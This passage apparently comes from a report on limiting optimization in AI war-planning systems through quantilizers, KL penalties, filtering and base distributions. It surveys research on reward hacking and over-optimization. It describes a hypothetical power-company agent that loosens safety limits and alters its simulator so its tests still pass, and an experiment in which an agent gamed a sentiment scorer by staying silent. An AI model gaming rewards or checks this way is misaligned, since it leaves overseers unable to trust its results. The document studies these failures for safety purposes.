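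| Method | Chance of the bad answer | Average acceptability | Chance if the bad answer scores 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 0.74 | 2% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 | 4% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 | 20% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 5% | 0.86 | nearly 100% |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0.40 | 100% |

With the original scores, a KL penalty does about as well as a quantilizer, but it fails when the reward contains one very large error. A designer can reduce this danger by limiting the range of the score. If the fastest and slowest plans differ by at most 20 hours and β is 10 hours, no plan can become more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as in the base. This caps probabilities much as a quantilizer does, so it limits expected cost in the same way.

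A KL penalty also has practical advantages. Developers can apply it throughout training, and the trained model then only needs to produce one answer instead of drawing and ranking ten or a hundred.

### Large errors and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when a KL penalty is reliable. If the measured reward is the true value plus an error, the answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, the chance of an error larger than t falls at least exponentially as t grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential, so rare, enormous errors can dominate the average.

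They proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof moves a little probability onto extremely high rewards. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. For rewards above a million, a one-in-100,000 chance gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the true value is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from the error, the measured reward can become very high in this way while the true value barely changes.

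If the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, the true value rises without limit as the designer relaxes the KL penalty, assuming that nothing else limits how good an option can be. A KL budget also limits the expected unmodeled cost if such costs are light-tailed across staff plans.

Heavy tails are a problem for quantilizers too. Kwa and colleagues also studied a system that draws from the base distribution but keeps only options that score above a threshold, which makes it a quantilizer where q is the share of options that pass. They proved that with heavy-tailed, independent error, the true value of the chosen options falls back to the base average as the threshold rises, because most of the highest-scoring options are ordinary ones with lucky errors. The probability cap still holds, but beyond some point lowering q gains nothing. With light enough tails, raising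 the threshold keeps producing better options.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They scored 30,000 random strings of text, then used the medium-sized model to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model, which were more realistic. The rewards looked mostly like a bell curve, though the medium-sized model's results on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text with extreme rewards. If a model used the best string they found 1 percent of the time, that would require 13.35 nats and add less than 0.03 to the average reward, so the string was hardly worth exploiting.

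These results are reassuring about those two models, but a campaign simulator could have different errors. Kwa and colleagues warn that heavy tails are common in the real world. They also found that light tails alone are not enough, because the independence assumption probably fails in practice. Earlier experiments had shown true quality falling as models trained harder against small reward models, even though those reward models seem to be light-tailed. This is probably because whatever earns an undeserved reward also makes the answer worse. In war planning, firing the neighboring division's shells would earn a plan a higher score than it deserves and also make the plan worse.

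Limiting the score prevents the extreme result but can also remove the penalty for making a bad outcome worse. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If its designer limits the reward, the program may be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. Similarly, a war planner whose score stopped counting casualties above 1,000 would have no incentive to prevent further ones.

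### Choosing the best of many drafts

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n drafts, is common in language models, so researchers have studied it closely. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that it comes close to the highest measured reward possible for a given KL divergence. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual pattern of over-optimization in training, in which the reward model's score keeps improving while actual quality eventually declines.

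Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed how this happens with best-of-n. Their upper bound on the loss has two parts. One shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a very good answer, while the other grows with the square root of n, because the sample is also more likely to include an answer that the reward model badly overrates. They proved that on some problems the loss does grow this way. The designer has to choose an n that balances the two, and may have no way of knowing which n does so for a particular question.

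The square root comes from measuring the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. By the same reasoning, a quantilizer's expected error is at most √(1/q) times the root-mean-square error on staff plans, an average that gives extra weight to large errors. If every staff plan hides a cost of 2 hours, the square-root limit on a 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is 6.3 hours, while the ordinary limit is 20. If one plan in 1,000 hides a cost of 1,000 hours and the rest hide none, the square-root limit is 100 hours and the ordinary limit is 10. A designer can use whichever is lower, but the square-root limit requires knowing something about how the costs are spread.

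Huang and colleagues also propose a replacement for best-of-n. It penalizes chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in an option's probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. The method is a compromise between a quantilizer, which multiplies the probability of every plan above the cutoff by the same amount, and a KL penalty, which multiplies it by an amount that grows exponentially with the score. Under the chi-squared penalty, the multiplier is zero below a cutoff and rises linearly with the score above it, so it has an upper limit if scores do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy did not fall.

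*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K. Its remedy draws on pessimism, the reinforcement learning practice of assuming the worst about unfamiliar options. With this remedy, accuracy kept improving as the system drew more samples.

Even a small flaw at the top of the ranking can matter. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tested a reward that scored the bottom 95 percent of 60,000 answers correctly but reversed the ranking of the top 5 percent. When about 50 or more answers were drawn, a softer rule that sometimes picked a lower-scoring answer earned about 10 percent more true reward than always picking the highest-scoring one. The researchers tuned that rule using the true rewards, which a war planner would not have.

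### Satisficing and side-effect penalties

The designer of a satisficing system has to specify what score is good enough, and a commander can often supply that threshold. For example, if reinforcements will reach the far bank in 60 hours, the brigade needs the crossing by then. A quantilizer doesn't need a threshold, but it needs a base distribution that people have reason to trust.

If a satisficing system picks at random from the staff plans that pass its threshold, it becomes a quantilizer whose q depends on how strict the threshold is. In the five-plan example, 10 percent of staff plans take the crossing within 44 hours, so that threshold gives the same result as q = 0.1. A threshold of 39 hours admits only plan A, which staffs write 2 percent of the time, so the system is 50 times as likely to choose plan A as a staff is to write it. Tightening the deadline by five hours therefore weakens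 the safety guarantee by a factor of five, and a commander might not realize this.

A side-effect penalty lowers a plan's score according to how much the plan changes the world beyond what the objective requires. The designer must choose a measure of change, a baseline to compare with and a weight for the penalty, all of which are hard to choose in war.

The designer could use the world as it is before the operation as the baseline. The brigade would then lose points for damage the enemy was going to do anyway. Using the world as it would have been if the brigade had stayed put avoids this, but it requires forecasting what the enemy would have done.

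The measure of change is harder still to define. A list of protected things, such as bridges and waterworks, covers only the harms someone thought of. A broader measure might count the options a plan destroys, such as the places trucks can no longer reach. But armies fight largely to take options away from the enemy. The designer would have to specify whose options count, which is difficult because a supply road may serve both a garrison and a town.

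Unlike quantilizers, side-effect penalties can permit a new plan that no staff would have written, provided that it does little damage. They can also discourage harm that staffs cause routinely. If human planners usually destroy the bridges behind a retreating enemy, a quantilizer will tend to do so as well. A designer can combine the two methods by subtracting from the score every harm that someone can name and measure, then quantilizing to limit the harms that remain.

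### Deriving q from the objective's error

A quantilizer's designer still has to choose q. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimizing a general-purpose AI system becomes harmful, so developers need a principled limit on optimization. Soft optimization, a proposal by Jeremy Gillen listed under January 2023 in the post index *Mild optimization*, is an attempt to calculate such a limit.

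The method starts with a model that estimates how good each plan is and how uncertain that estimate is. The designer tests the model on ordinary plans that were held out of training and whose true value is known, which gives an upper limit on the model's average error. The system then considers every set of true values consistent with that limit and finds the way of choosing plans that does best in the worst case. In a toy example with 40 policies, the calculated q fell from 0.63 to 0.02 as information about the objective improved.

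If the designer knows only a limit on the average gap between the score and the true value, the best rule is always a quantilizer. With more detailed information, the best rule can be different. For example, it might exclude the very top of the ranking if the estimates there are too uncertain.

Planners can optimize harder when they know the costs better. In the earlier example of staff plans whose speed follows a bell curve, the best guarantee comes from keeping about 30 percent of the plans if hidden costs average 2 hours, about 10 percent if they average half an hour, and about 5 percent if they average 12 minutes.

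Setting a limit on how low q can go requires someone to know the true cost of a fair sample of plans. Armies have records of past operations and of exercises graded by experienced officers, but these cover only the costs that someone noticed. A limit based on them could therefore be too loose for the harms that quantilizing is meant to control. Even so, it would give a commander under pressure a reason not to keep lowering q.

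*AISC team report soft optimization bayes and goodhart*, by a team at the research program AI Safety Camp, examines why a system that knows its objective is unreliable should need any outside restraint. If the system's beliefs about the true value of each option are well calibrated, maximizing expected value is the best policy, because the system will already have marked down any score that looks too good to be true.

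In one of the team's examples, some scores are much noisier than others. Options with very high scores then have only average true value, because an extreme score is more likely to come from a large error than from a very good option. A system that accounts for this will choose an option with a moderately high score. But a real system must estimate how noisy its scores are, and if the estimate is wrong, maximizing brings the original problem back. On this view, quantilizing protects against mistakes in the system's beliefs about its own objective, and a system with better beliefs would need less of it.

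### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives mathematical conditions under which a very capable system needs some restraint. It covers objectives that score only outcomes and that the designer fixes before the system learns about its environment. The system then learns exactly what each policy would lead to and picks the one that maximizes the objective.

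Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. One is a system that acts with no information. A robot with a randomly set, untrained network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The other is a superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen objective, and would probably rearrange the world into something people couldn't live with. They set a safety threshold between the two and call anything below it catastrophic.

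Their main theorem gives the least information about human preferences that an objective must contain to keep the system above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V, v)

Here V is the safety threshold, and v is half a standard deviation more than the value of maximizing the best uninformed objective. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. For each outcome, a capable system has some chance of bringing it about when it tries, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the largest of these chances.

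D grows with the amount of information needed to identify a safe outcome. But a given outcome may be impossible in the system's actual environment, so the objective must also cover roughly 1/p alternatives. Suppose V is 0.5, while v and p are both one in a billion. D is then about 14 bits, and the objective needs at least 14 billion bits, or 1.7 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues think that real cases need much more. For a system that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, with millions or billions of alternatives to cover.

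The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that people's preferences about one outcome reveal nothing about their preferences for any other, and are unrelated to what the system can achieve. Real preferences are not like this, since someone who wants the town's water to keep running wants it in millions of slightly different futures. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that people value equally. Marklund and colleagues argue that the information needed could still be enormous, because the outcomes in a group might all be out of reach.

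That argument is weaker where some broad group of outcomes is nearly always attainable. If the brigade can almost always hold its position, for example, p is close to 1 and the theorem requires only about 14 bits. The result therefore doesn't show that every outcome-based war objective leads to disaster. It is most worrying for open-ended objectives in complicated environments, where no such group of outcomes is reliably attainable.

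Their example of a power company is closer to military planning than the robots. The company scores a software agent on the number of outages and on periodic safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce the outage count, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both measures improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The company could forbid these two tricks once it knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. The organizers of EURISKO's tournament had the same problem when they repaired the tournament's rules.

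Marklund and colleagues also show, in a result they call Goldilocks' Law, that a restrained system can be useful even when its objective contains very little information. The system starts from a random choice among the best policies available to someone with no information, and a KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point. However few bits the designer can provide, some objective of that size, combined with some penalty strength, does better than the starting point, provided some of the starting policies have a chance of being better than others.

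The theorem shows that a suitable objective and penalty exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them or an estimate of the improvement. A quantilizer with a fairly large q would probably benefit in the same way, though this is an inference, since the proof covers only KL penalties. Staff plans would also be a very different starting point from random behavior. They are far more useful and, because competent people write them, can do far more harm.

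Besides limiting capability, Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers keep revising the objective as they see what the system does with it. If a commander rejected a plan because it wasted shells, the designers could add shell use to the score before the next operation. Quantilizing would make this safer, since fewer of the early mistakes would be disasters.

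## Whose plans should form the base distribution?

All of a quantilizer's guarantees are relative to its base distribution, so they offer little protection if that distribution is full of reckless plans. MIRI cautions that the method depends strongly on how designers specify this distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in designing AI agents that are part of the world they act on, compares a good base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks at random will very probably get a sound apple without inspecting any, but they need some reason to believe the heap is mostly sound. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such trusted distributions come from.

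There are five main candidates for the base distribution over war plans. A live staff could write plans for the problem at hand. Designers could instead use archives of war and exercise plans, build a generator that assembles plans from doctrinal templates, or train an imitation model on staff plans. They could also use a uniform distribution over all feasible plans.

A good base distribution would pass four tests. The system could draw thousands of plans from it. Those plans would fit the present war. Someone would know roughly what such plans cost when armies carry them out, since the guaranteed limit on the system's expected cost is a multiple of that figure. Commanders would have good reason to trust the source.

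| Source of plans | Thousands of samples? | Fits the present war? | Costs known? | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live staff | No | Yes | Partly, from similar staffs' past plans | Yes |
| Archives | Perhaps, but few on any one problem | Seldom | Only for plans that armies carried out | Partly |
| Doctrinal templates | Yes | If the templates cover it | No | The parts are, the combinations are not |
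| Imitation model | Yes | If the prompt describes it well | Only if it matches real staffs | Depends on testing |
| Uniform spread | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### A live staff writes too few plans

A live staff does best on fit and trust, but it cannot write enough plans. A system with n plans to choose from can't use a q below 1/n, so with three plans the lowest possible q is 1/3. In the earlier example, where the speed of staff plans follows a bell curve, taking the fastest of three independent plans gains about 8.5 hours over the average plan, compared with 17.5 hours for an exact 0.1-quantilizer.

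Staffs deliberately make their three courses of action different, so the options are not independent draws. The probability cap still holds, as it does with best-of-ten, because taking the fastest of the three can't make a plan more than three times as likely as picking one of them at random would. But the base now includes options that commanders would have rejected. If the third option is usually there only to make up the number, nobody has any record of what it costs in practice.

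An army could give the same problem to ten staffs and collect 30 plans, enough for q = 0.1 with three plans in the top tenth. Collecting thousands would be much harder. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public affairs article, describes DASH 3, a 2025 experiment in which American, Canadian and British operators worked on problems such as moving aircraft to new bases. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action. At 19 minutes each, one team would need about 317 hours to write 1,000 of them, even for these tactical problems, which were far smaller than a campaign.

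Software can produce many plans quickly. In DASH 2, an earlier experiment on matching weapons to targets, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). If a designer quantilized over those solutions, the base would be the vendor's software, and the cap would be relative to whatever that software tends to produce. The department also reports that adjusting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. A single update can therefore change the base substantially, and cost records from the old version may no longer apply.

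Small samples also make it hard to estimate how often the staff writes a disastrous plan. If none of 30 plans is disastrous, the staff's true rate could still be almost one in ten, at 95 percent confidence. To keep a 0.1-quantilizer's chance of disaster below one in a hundred, the designer needs a staff whose rate is below one in a thousand. Showing that would take about 3,000 plans with no disasters, even if graders could recognize every disastrous plan by reading it.

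The probability that a staff would write a given plan also has no obvious definition. A perfect predictor of a particular staff on a particular morning would put nearly all the probability on a single plan, leaving a quantilizer little to choose from. The spread has to come from things that could easily have been different, such as which officers were on duty or which option someone happened to mention first. Designers can vary these on purpose, but they should not change facts about the military situation, such as the depth of a river, because the staff would then be planning for a different situation.

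The plans in the base distribution need to vary in quality. *When to use quantilization* concludes that, even under the assumptions that favor quantilizers, copying people is better unless some fairly common actions do substantially better than the average one. If ten staffs all proposed the same night attack on the bridge, their plans would make a trustworthy base, but quantilizing over them would be useless because there would be no better plan to select.

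### Archives and doctrinal templates

Military headquarters already hold many written plans. The U.S. Army War College's *Contingency Plans* explains that US commanders write contingency plans in advance for crises that might happen, and that many of these plans respond to classified directives. An outside developer could not get them, and even one with clearance would find few plans for the same enemy in the same place.

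Old plans fit new wars poorly because so much depends on the enemy. Park and colleagues stress that plans rest heavily on what the staff expects the enemy to do, and that a maneuver plan built on a wrong forecast may fail. An archived plan for the same river would be a bad sample if it was written when the defenders had no drones. Most archived plans also concern wars that never happened, so the archive shows what officers considered acceptable but not what harm the plans would have caused. Exercise plans are a little better because umpires recorded what happened in the exercise.

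A doctrinal generator can produce as many plans as the designer wants. It might combine a form of attack, a main effort, a start time and a scheme of artillery fire, each taken from a manual. Park and colleagues say rule-based planning systems are reliable and easy to interpret, and an officer could trace each element of a generated plan to its source.

But manuals list options and don't record how often staffs choose them. The designer has to supply those probabilities, and giving every template equal weight is just a uniform distribution over templates. The designer also has to account for which techniques go together. A silent boat crossing and an hour of preparatory shelling are both standard, but few officers would order the shelling on the same stretch of river just before the boats set out. Archives show how often staffs used each technique and which ones they used together, so they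 would be more useful for setting these probabilities than as a base in their own right.

Of the candidates, only an imitation model might supply thousands of plans for the present war that still resemble officers' work. How faithfully current models can do this needs to be tested. Even a capable model may imitate people poorly. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a hypothetical AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human would. When it imitates a human filling in the grid, it will usually fail to solve the puzzle, so a quantilizer that uses those imitations as its base will rarely find a solution to select. Similarly, a model might be able to calculate a good supply schedule but not reproduce a logistics officer's reasoning. Few of its imitated plans would then contain a schedule that works.

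### Why equal weight for every plan is dangerous

A uniform distribution is the most dangerous of the five if plans can be free text or computer code, even though it seems neutral because nobody has to decide which officers to trust.

Suppose a computer writes strategies at random, one bit at a time, and stops when a strategy is complete. Any particular n-bit strategy has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the best strategy that fits in n bits has probability at least 2⁻ⁿ. If q is at most 2⁻ⁿ, every strategy in the quantilizer's top q fraction scores at least as well as that one.

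Conversely, a maximizer could search a fixed list of random strategies for one in the top fraction q. It would expect to find one within roughly the first 1/q entries, and writing down that entry's number takes about log₂(1/q) bits. A quantilizer over all strategies therefore performs about as well as a maximizer whose answer is limited to log₂(1/q) bits plus a constant number of bits to specify the list.

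Setting q = 0.1 gives 3.3 bits of selection, which is too few to be dangerous or useful. Nearly all random strategies are useless, so the designer has to make q extremely small to get a workable plan. Suppose a good plan for the river crossing takes 1,000 bits to write, while an instruction to run a maximizer on the stated objective takes only 200. The instruction is then 2⁸⁰⁰ times as common in the base as the plan. As the designer lowers q in search of good plans, the top slice will come to consist largely of instructions like this one, because they are short and the maximizers they start score so well. The quantilizer still can't make any strategy more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base, but 1/q is now too large for that cap to offer any real protection.

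The same few bits are far more useful when the base distribution is human. If people steering a robot by joystick succeed in making coffee half the time, the best quarter of their attempts will beat their average. Choosing that quarter takes only two bits, and it contains only things people would do anyway.

A short menu of plans avoids most of this danger. Five routes, four start times and three lead battalions give 60 plans, none of which is an instruction to run a program. But a uniform distribution over them still gives a route through a minefield the same weight as a good road. Restricting the distribution to feasible plans also doesn't always exclude maximizers, because by late 2026 it is feasible to order an AI system to plan the artillery fire, and that order is very short.

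*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that many kinds of decision-maker tend to favor the larger of two sets of outcomes under most objectives a designer might give them. Gaining power usually makes more outcomes reachable, so these decision-makers tend to seek it. The proof for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, but the paper conjectures that the result extends to any base in which every option in the larger set is at least as likely as every option in the smaller one. A base of plans from staffs that seldom propose seizing extra control would not meet this condition, so neither the proof nor the conjecture covers a quantilizer that uses it.

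### What happens when reviewers filter the plans

Staffs send the commander only some of their drafts, after lawyers check whether a plan is legal and other officers check whether it is feasible. In DASH 3, according to Henley, only 48 percent of the human courses of action counted as viable and tactically valid. A quantilizer needs a similar review before it ranks the plans, because a plan that relies on boats the brigade doesn't have may look very fast. Without the review, plans like that could fill the top tenth.

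Let p be the share of plans that pass. Discarding the others makes each surviving plan 1/p times as likely, and quantilizing then multiplies its probability by up to 1/q. If p(a) is still the probability that the unfiltered staff writes plan a, the new cap is

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/(pq)

With p = 0.48 and q = 0.1, a plan can become about 21 times as likely as it was among the staff's unfiltered plans. If staffs write a costly plan once in 1,000 attempts and it passes review, the quantilizer could choose it up to 2.1 percent of the time, compared with up to 1 percent without the review.

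Filtering can still lower the expected cost, depending on which plans it removes. The limit is 1/q times the average unmodeled cost of the plans that pass. It falls if the rejected plans carried more than their share of the hidden cost. Suppose staff plans hide an average cost of 2 hours and 48 percent of them pass:

| Share of all hidden cost that was in the rejected plans | Average hidden cost of plans that pass | Limit for a 0.1-quantilizer |
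|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| 75% | 1.0 hours | 10 hours |
| 52% | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| 25% | 3.1 hours | 31 hours |

The filter rejects 52 percent of the plans, so it helps only if it removes more than 52 percent of the hidden cost. A legal review probably removes more than that, since a plan that breaks the law of war is likely to do other damage that nobody scored. A feasibility review might not, because counting boats reveals nothing about the town's water supply, and a careful plan with many steps to protect civilians may fail the review more often than a simple, brutal one.

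Flaws that reviewers can't see become more common after filtering. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts DASH 3, whose organizers observed no hallucinations, with other recent Air Force tests in which experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors. Obvious errors are less of a problem because reviewers will throw out the plans that contain them.

A designer who wants to keep the cap at 10 after this filter has to raise q to about 0.21. Three successive reviews that each pass half the remaining plans leave an eighth of the original plans, so a 0.1-quantilizer could make a surviving plan 80 times as likely as the original staff would.

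The extra factor of 1/p matters less if people's trust is based on reviewed plans. Commanders normally act on plans that have passed legal and feasibility checks, so the historical record of costs is mostly about those plans. If the AI system's plans go through the same checks to the same standard, the reviewed plans are the proper base and the cap is 1/q. This doesn't apply to a new filter, or to one that designers keep adjusting until they like the results.

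### Asking for an unusually capable planner

With an imitation model, designers can also change the base distribution by changing the prompt. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers asking a model for the actions of a "good and extremely capable person". He expects this to produce work at the top of the human range, but also to raise the odds of a bad outcome. For example, the model might play a biologist whose very beneficial invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. The word "good" is also unreliable, because the model may play someone who only thinks he is good.

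Prompting for an unusually capable planner has the same mathematical effect as filtering. If one planner in 50 is that capable, the prompt can make a given plan up to 50 times as likely, and adding a 0.1-quantilizer raises the cap to 500. The prompt lowers the expected unmodeled harm only if capable planners cause less of it than ordinary ones, by enough to offset any harder selection. They may well cause less, since experience teaches officers about harms that manuals omit. But brilliant plans are often unusual, and armies have less experience of the harm unusual plans cause.

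This calculation assumes that the imagined planner is human. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a machine by 2022. A predictive model that has learned this will partly imitate an AI when asked for an exceptional plan. Suppose AI systems wrote 1 percent of the plans in its training data, and half of those are exceptional, compared with 1 percent of the human plans. AI systems then wrote about a third of the exceptional plans. If the model is prompted for exceptional plans, about a third of the supposedly human base distribution therefore comes from a source that nobody chose to trust.

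Drawing many samples and keeping the best has a similar effect even without the prompt. Jermyn worries that the best sample may be an imitation of someone more capable than any living person, or of a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable human. How much this matters for war plans depends on whether the model associates very strong plans with AI authors, which it increasingly will as staffs use AI to write.

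*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests, as a possible remedy, training only on material from the past, when powerful AI systems were less likely to exist. But war plans need to fit the present war. Staff work from before 2020 would give a model few AI authors to imitate, though it would not cover the drones, sensors and tactics of a war in 2026. Labeling each training document by who or what wrote it seems better for an army that controls its own archives.

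### Combining the staffs of several countries

Allies could pool their plans, which would give the system more plans and more variety and let each country see its own officers' work in the base. The simplest method is to pick a country at random and draw one of its staff's plans, but a single bad source can do a lot of harm. Suppose one of three staffs writes a disastrous plan 10 percent of the time, the other two never do, and that plan scores highest. It makes up 3.3 percent of the mixture, so a 0.1-quantilizer will choose it a third of the time.

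*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that favors options on which several sources agree. The user chooses s, the number of the k sources to treat as safe, without having to know which ones they are. The algorithm draws an option from the mixture of all k sources and looks up its probability under each one. It accepts the option with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R tries, it gives no answer.

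With three staffs and s = 2, the disastrous plan has probabilities of 10, 0 and 0 percent. The two smallest average zero, so the algorithm never accepts it. A plan with probabilities of 30, 20 and 10 percent has an average of 20, and its two smallest probabilities average 15, so the algorithm accepts it 75 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any definition of unsafe, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance among the safest s sources. However, the algorithm also rejects a brilliant plan that only one staff would think of.

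This works better the more the staffs agree. Each plan has an average of the s smallest probabilities that the staffs give it, and Z is the sum of these averages over all plans. The chance of getting no answer in R tries is (1 − Z)^R. With ten tries, that is 11 percent if Z is 0.2 and 90 percent if Z is 0.01. If the system keeps drawing until it has enough accepted plans and then quantilizes over them, the limit on risk becomes 1/(Zq) times the average for the safest s staffs, which is 50 times that average if Z is 0.2 and q is 0.1. This limit follows from combining the two guarantees, and Z plays the same role in it as the pass share p of a filter.

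Human staffs can't report the probability that they would have written another country's plan, so the method would need a model that imitates each staff. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Treating differently worded versions of the same plan as one plan would increase the overlap. The method doesn't help if all the staffs make the same mistake, which could well happen with allies who attend each other's staff colleges and share doctrine.

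### How much detail the base must include

Plans range from a page to a shelf of documents. The U.S. Army War College lists four levels of detail in U.S. contingency planning. A commander's estimate sets out several courses of action, perhaps in a memorandum. A base plan adds the major forces, the concepts of support and a timeline. A concept plan is an abbreviated operation plan. The fourth level, the full operation plan, has every annex and a schedule for moving specific units into the theater.

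The probability cap applies only to the parts of a plan that the base distribution covers. Suppose the system quantilizes over one-page outlines and chooses a boat crossing upstream, and an AI planner then fills in the details to save as much time as possible. Officers given that outline would run the supply trucks past the hospital 1 percent of the time, while the AI does so every time. With q set at 0.1, quantilizing can make the outline up to ten times as likely as it would be under the staff, and the AI makes the hospital route a hundred times as likely given the outline. The complete plan can therefore be 1,000 times as likely as it would be under the staff.

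The cap for the complete plan remains 1/q if the details come from human officers or from a model that accurately imitates them. Quantilizing each part separately multiplies the caps. If the system keeps the better half of the possibilities for each of ten annexes, the combined cap is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, before counting the choice of outline. Sampling and ranking complete plans keeps the cap at 1/q, but requires thousands of them.

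A live staff could write a few dozen outlines for the same problem, but not a few dozen full operation plans. So the practical compromise is probably to quantilize over outlines that specify the details most likely to do serious harm, such as targets, routes through towns and the use of scarce ammunition, and to leave the remaining annexes to the officers who would normally write them.

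## Can a language model stand in for a human staff?

A quantilizer that needs thousands of plans for the present war will probably have to draw them from an imitation model. Its guarantee then limits the expected unmodeled cost to 1/q times the average unmodeled cost of the model's plans, even if the staff's plans would have cost less. Suppose the model writes a plan with an unmodeled cost of 10,000 once in 1,000 attempts, and no staff would write it. That plan adds 10 to the average for the model's plans, and a 0.1-quantilizer can raise that contribution to 100.

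Ordinary training does little to remove plans that no human staff would write. Developers train an imitation model to give high probability to what people actually wrote. If the model puts 1 percent of its probability on plans that no staff would write and otherwise matches staffs perfectly, it scores only about 0.01 nats per plan worse. It would score far worse if it gave almost no probability to something that staffs do write, so training mainly pushes it to cover everything they do.

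*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a related point about KL limits. A trusted person and an AI system can both have a tiny KL divergence from the same imitation model, while the system's divergence from the person is infinite. This happens if the model and the system both occasionally take an action that the person never takes.

### Why an imitator can't rule out strange behavior

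Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how a person behaves. It initially gives simpler hypotheses more weight, then shifts weight toward those that predict the person's actions well, and uses the weighted average of all the predictions. Nobody could build this imitator, but it represents extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

Their argument begins with a new situation, such as the enemy jamming all satellite navigation for the first time. One hypothesis is that the staff will go on planning as it always has. Another is that the staff plans as it always has until the first such jamming, and then does whatever takes ground fastest. Both fit every record from before the jamming equally well, so the imitator has to assign some probability to the second, even if no officer would behave that way.

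An optimizer can then find this behavior and make it much more likely. The behavior also tends to be simple, meaning that a short program can describe it, because "search for whatever scores highest" is a short instruction. An imitator that favors simple hypotheses is especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior.

The leftover probability depends on how many bits it takes to describe the change. If the extra clause takes Δ bits, the altered hypothesis starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original, and no evidence from before the event can reduce that ratio. Every hypothesis has an altered version of this kind, so the imitator assigns the score-seeking behavior a total probability of at least about 2^−Δ.

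Theorem 1 turns this into a statement about KL divergence. Take any objective U, any event E that has never happened before, and any target v below the best expected score available. Once E occurs, some policy π has an expected score above v and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / log 2

Here ξ is the imitator, and K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. The last term is K of the product of v and the probability that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. The small constant d covers the code for searching through policies.

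The limit doesn't depend on how safely the person behaved. More training data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number falls extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

Such events are probably more common in war than in driving. The first use of a new weapon or the first closure of a particular strait takes only a few words to describe but may have no counterpart in a staff's records. Enemies also try to create situations that the other side hasn't planned for. Applying the theorem to war is an inference, and it also requires assuming that a near-maximal score is dangerous, which the theorem doesn't prove.

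### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An AI agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate program scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent trained to earn high scores. The agent started as a copy of Mixtral and could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats in total per conversation.

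With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which the scoring program counted as neutral, worth 0.5. The first few silences used much of the KL budget, but after that Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little more. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more exchanges into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could stay silent only part of the time.

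GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts. It chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time, and over the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time.

A limit of 10 nats allows a system to always do something that its starting model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from human behavior than from Mixtral, its starting model.

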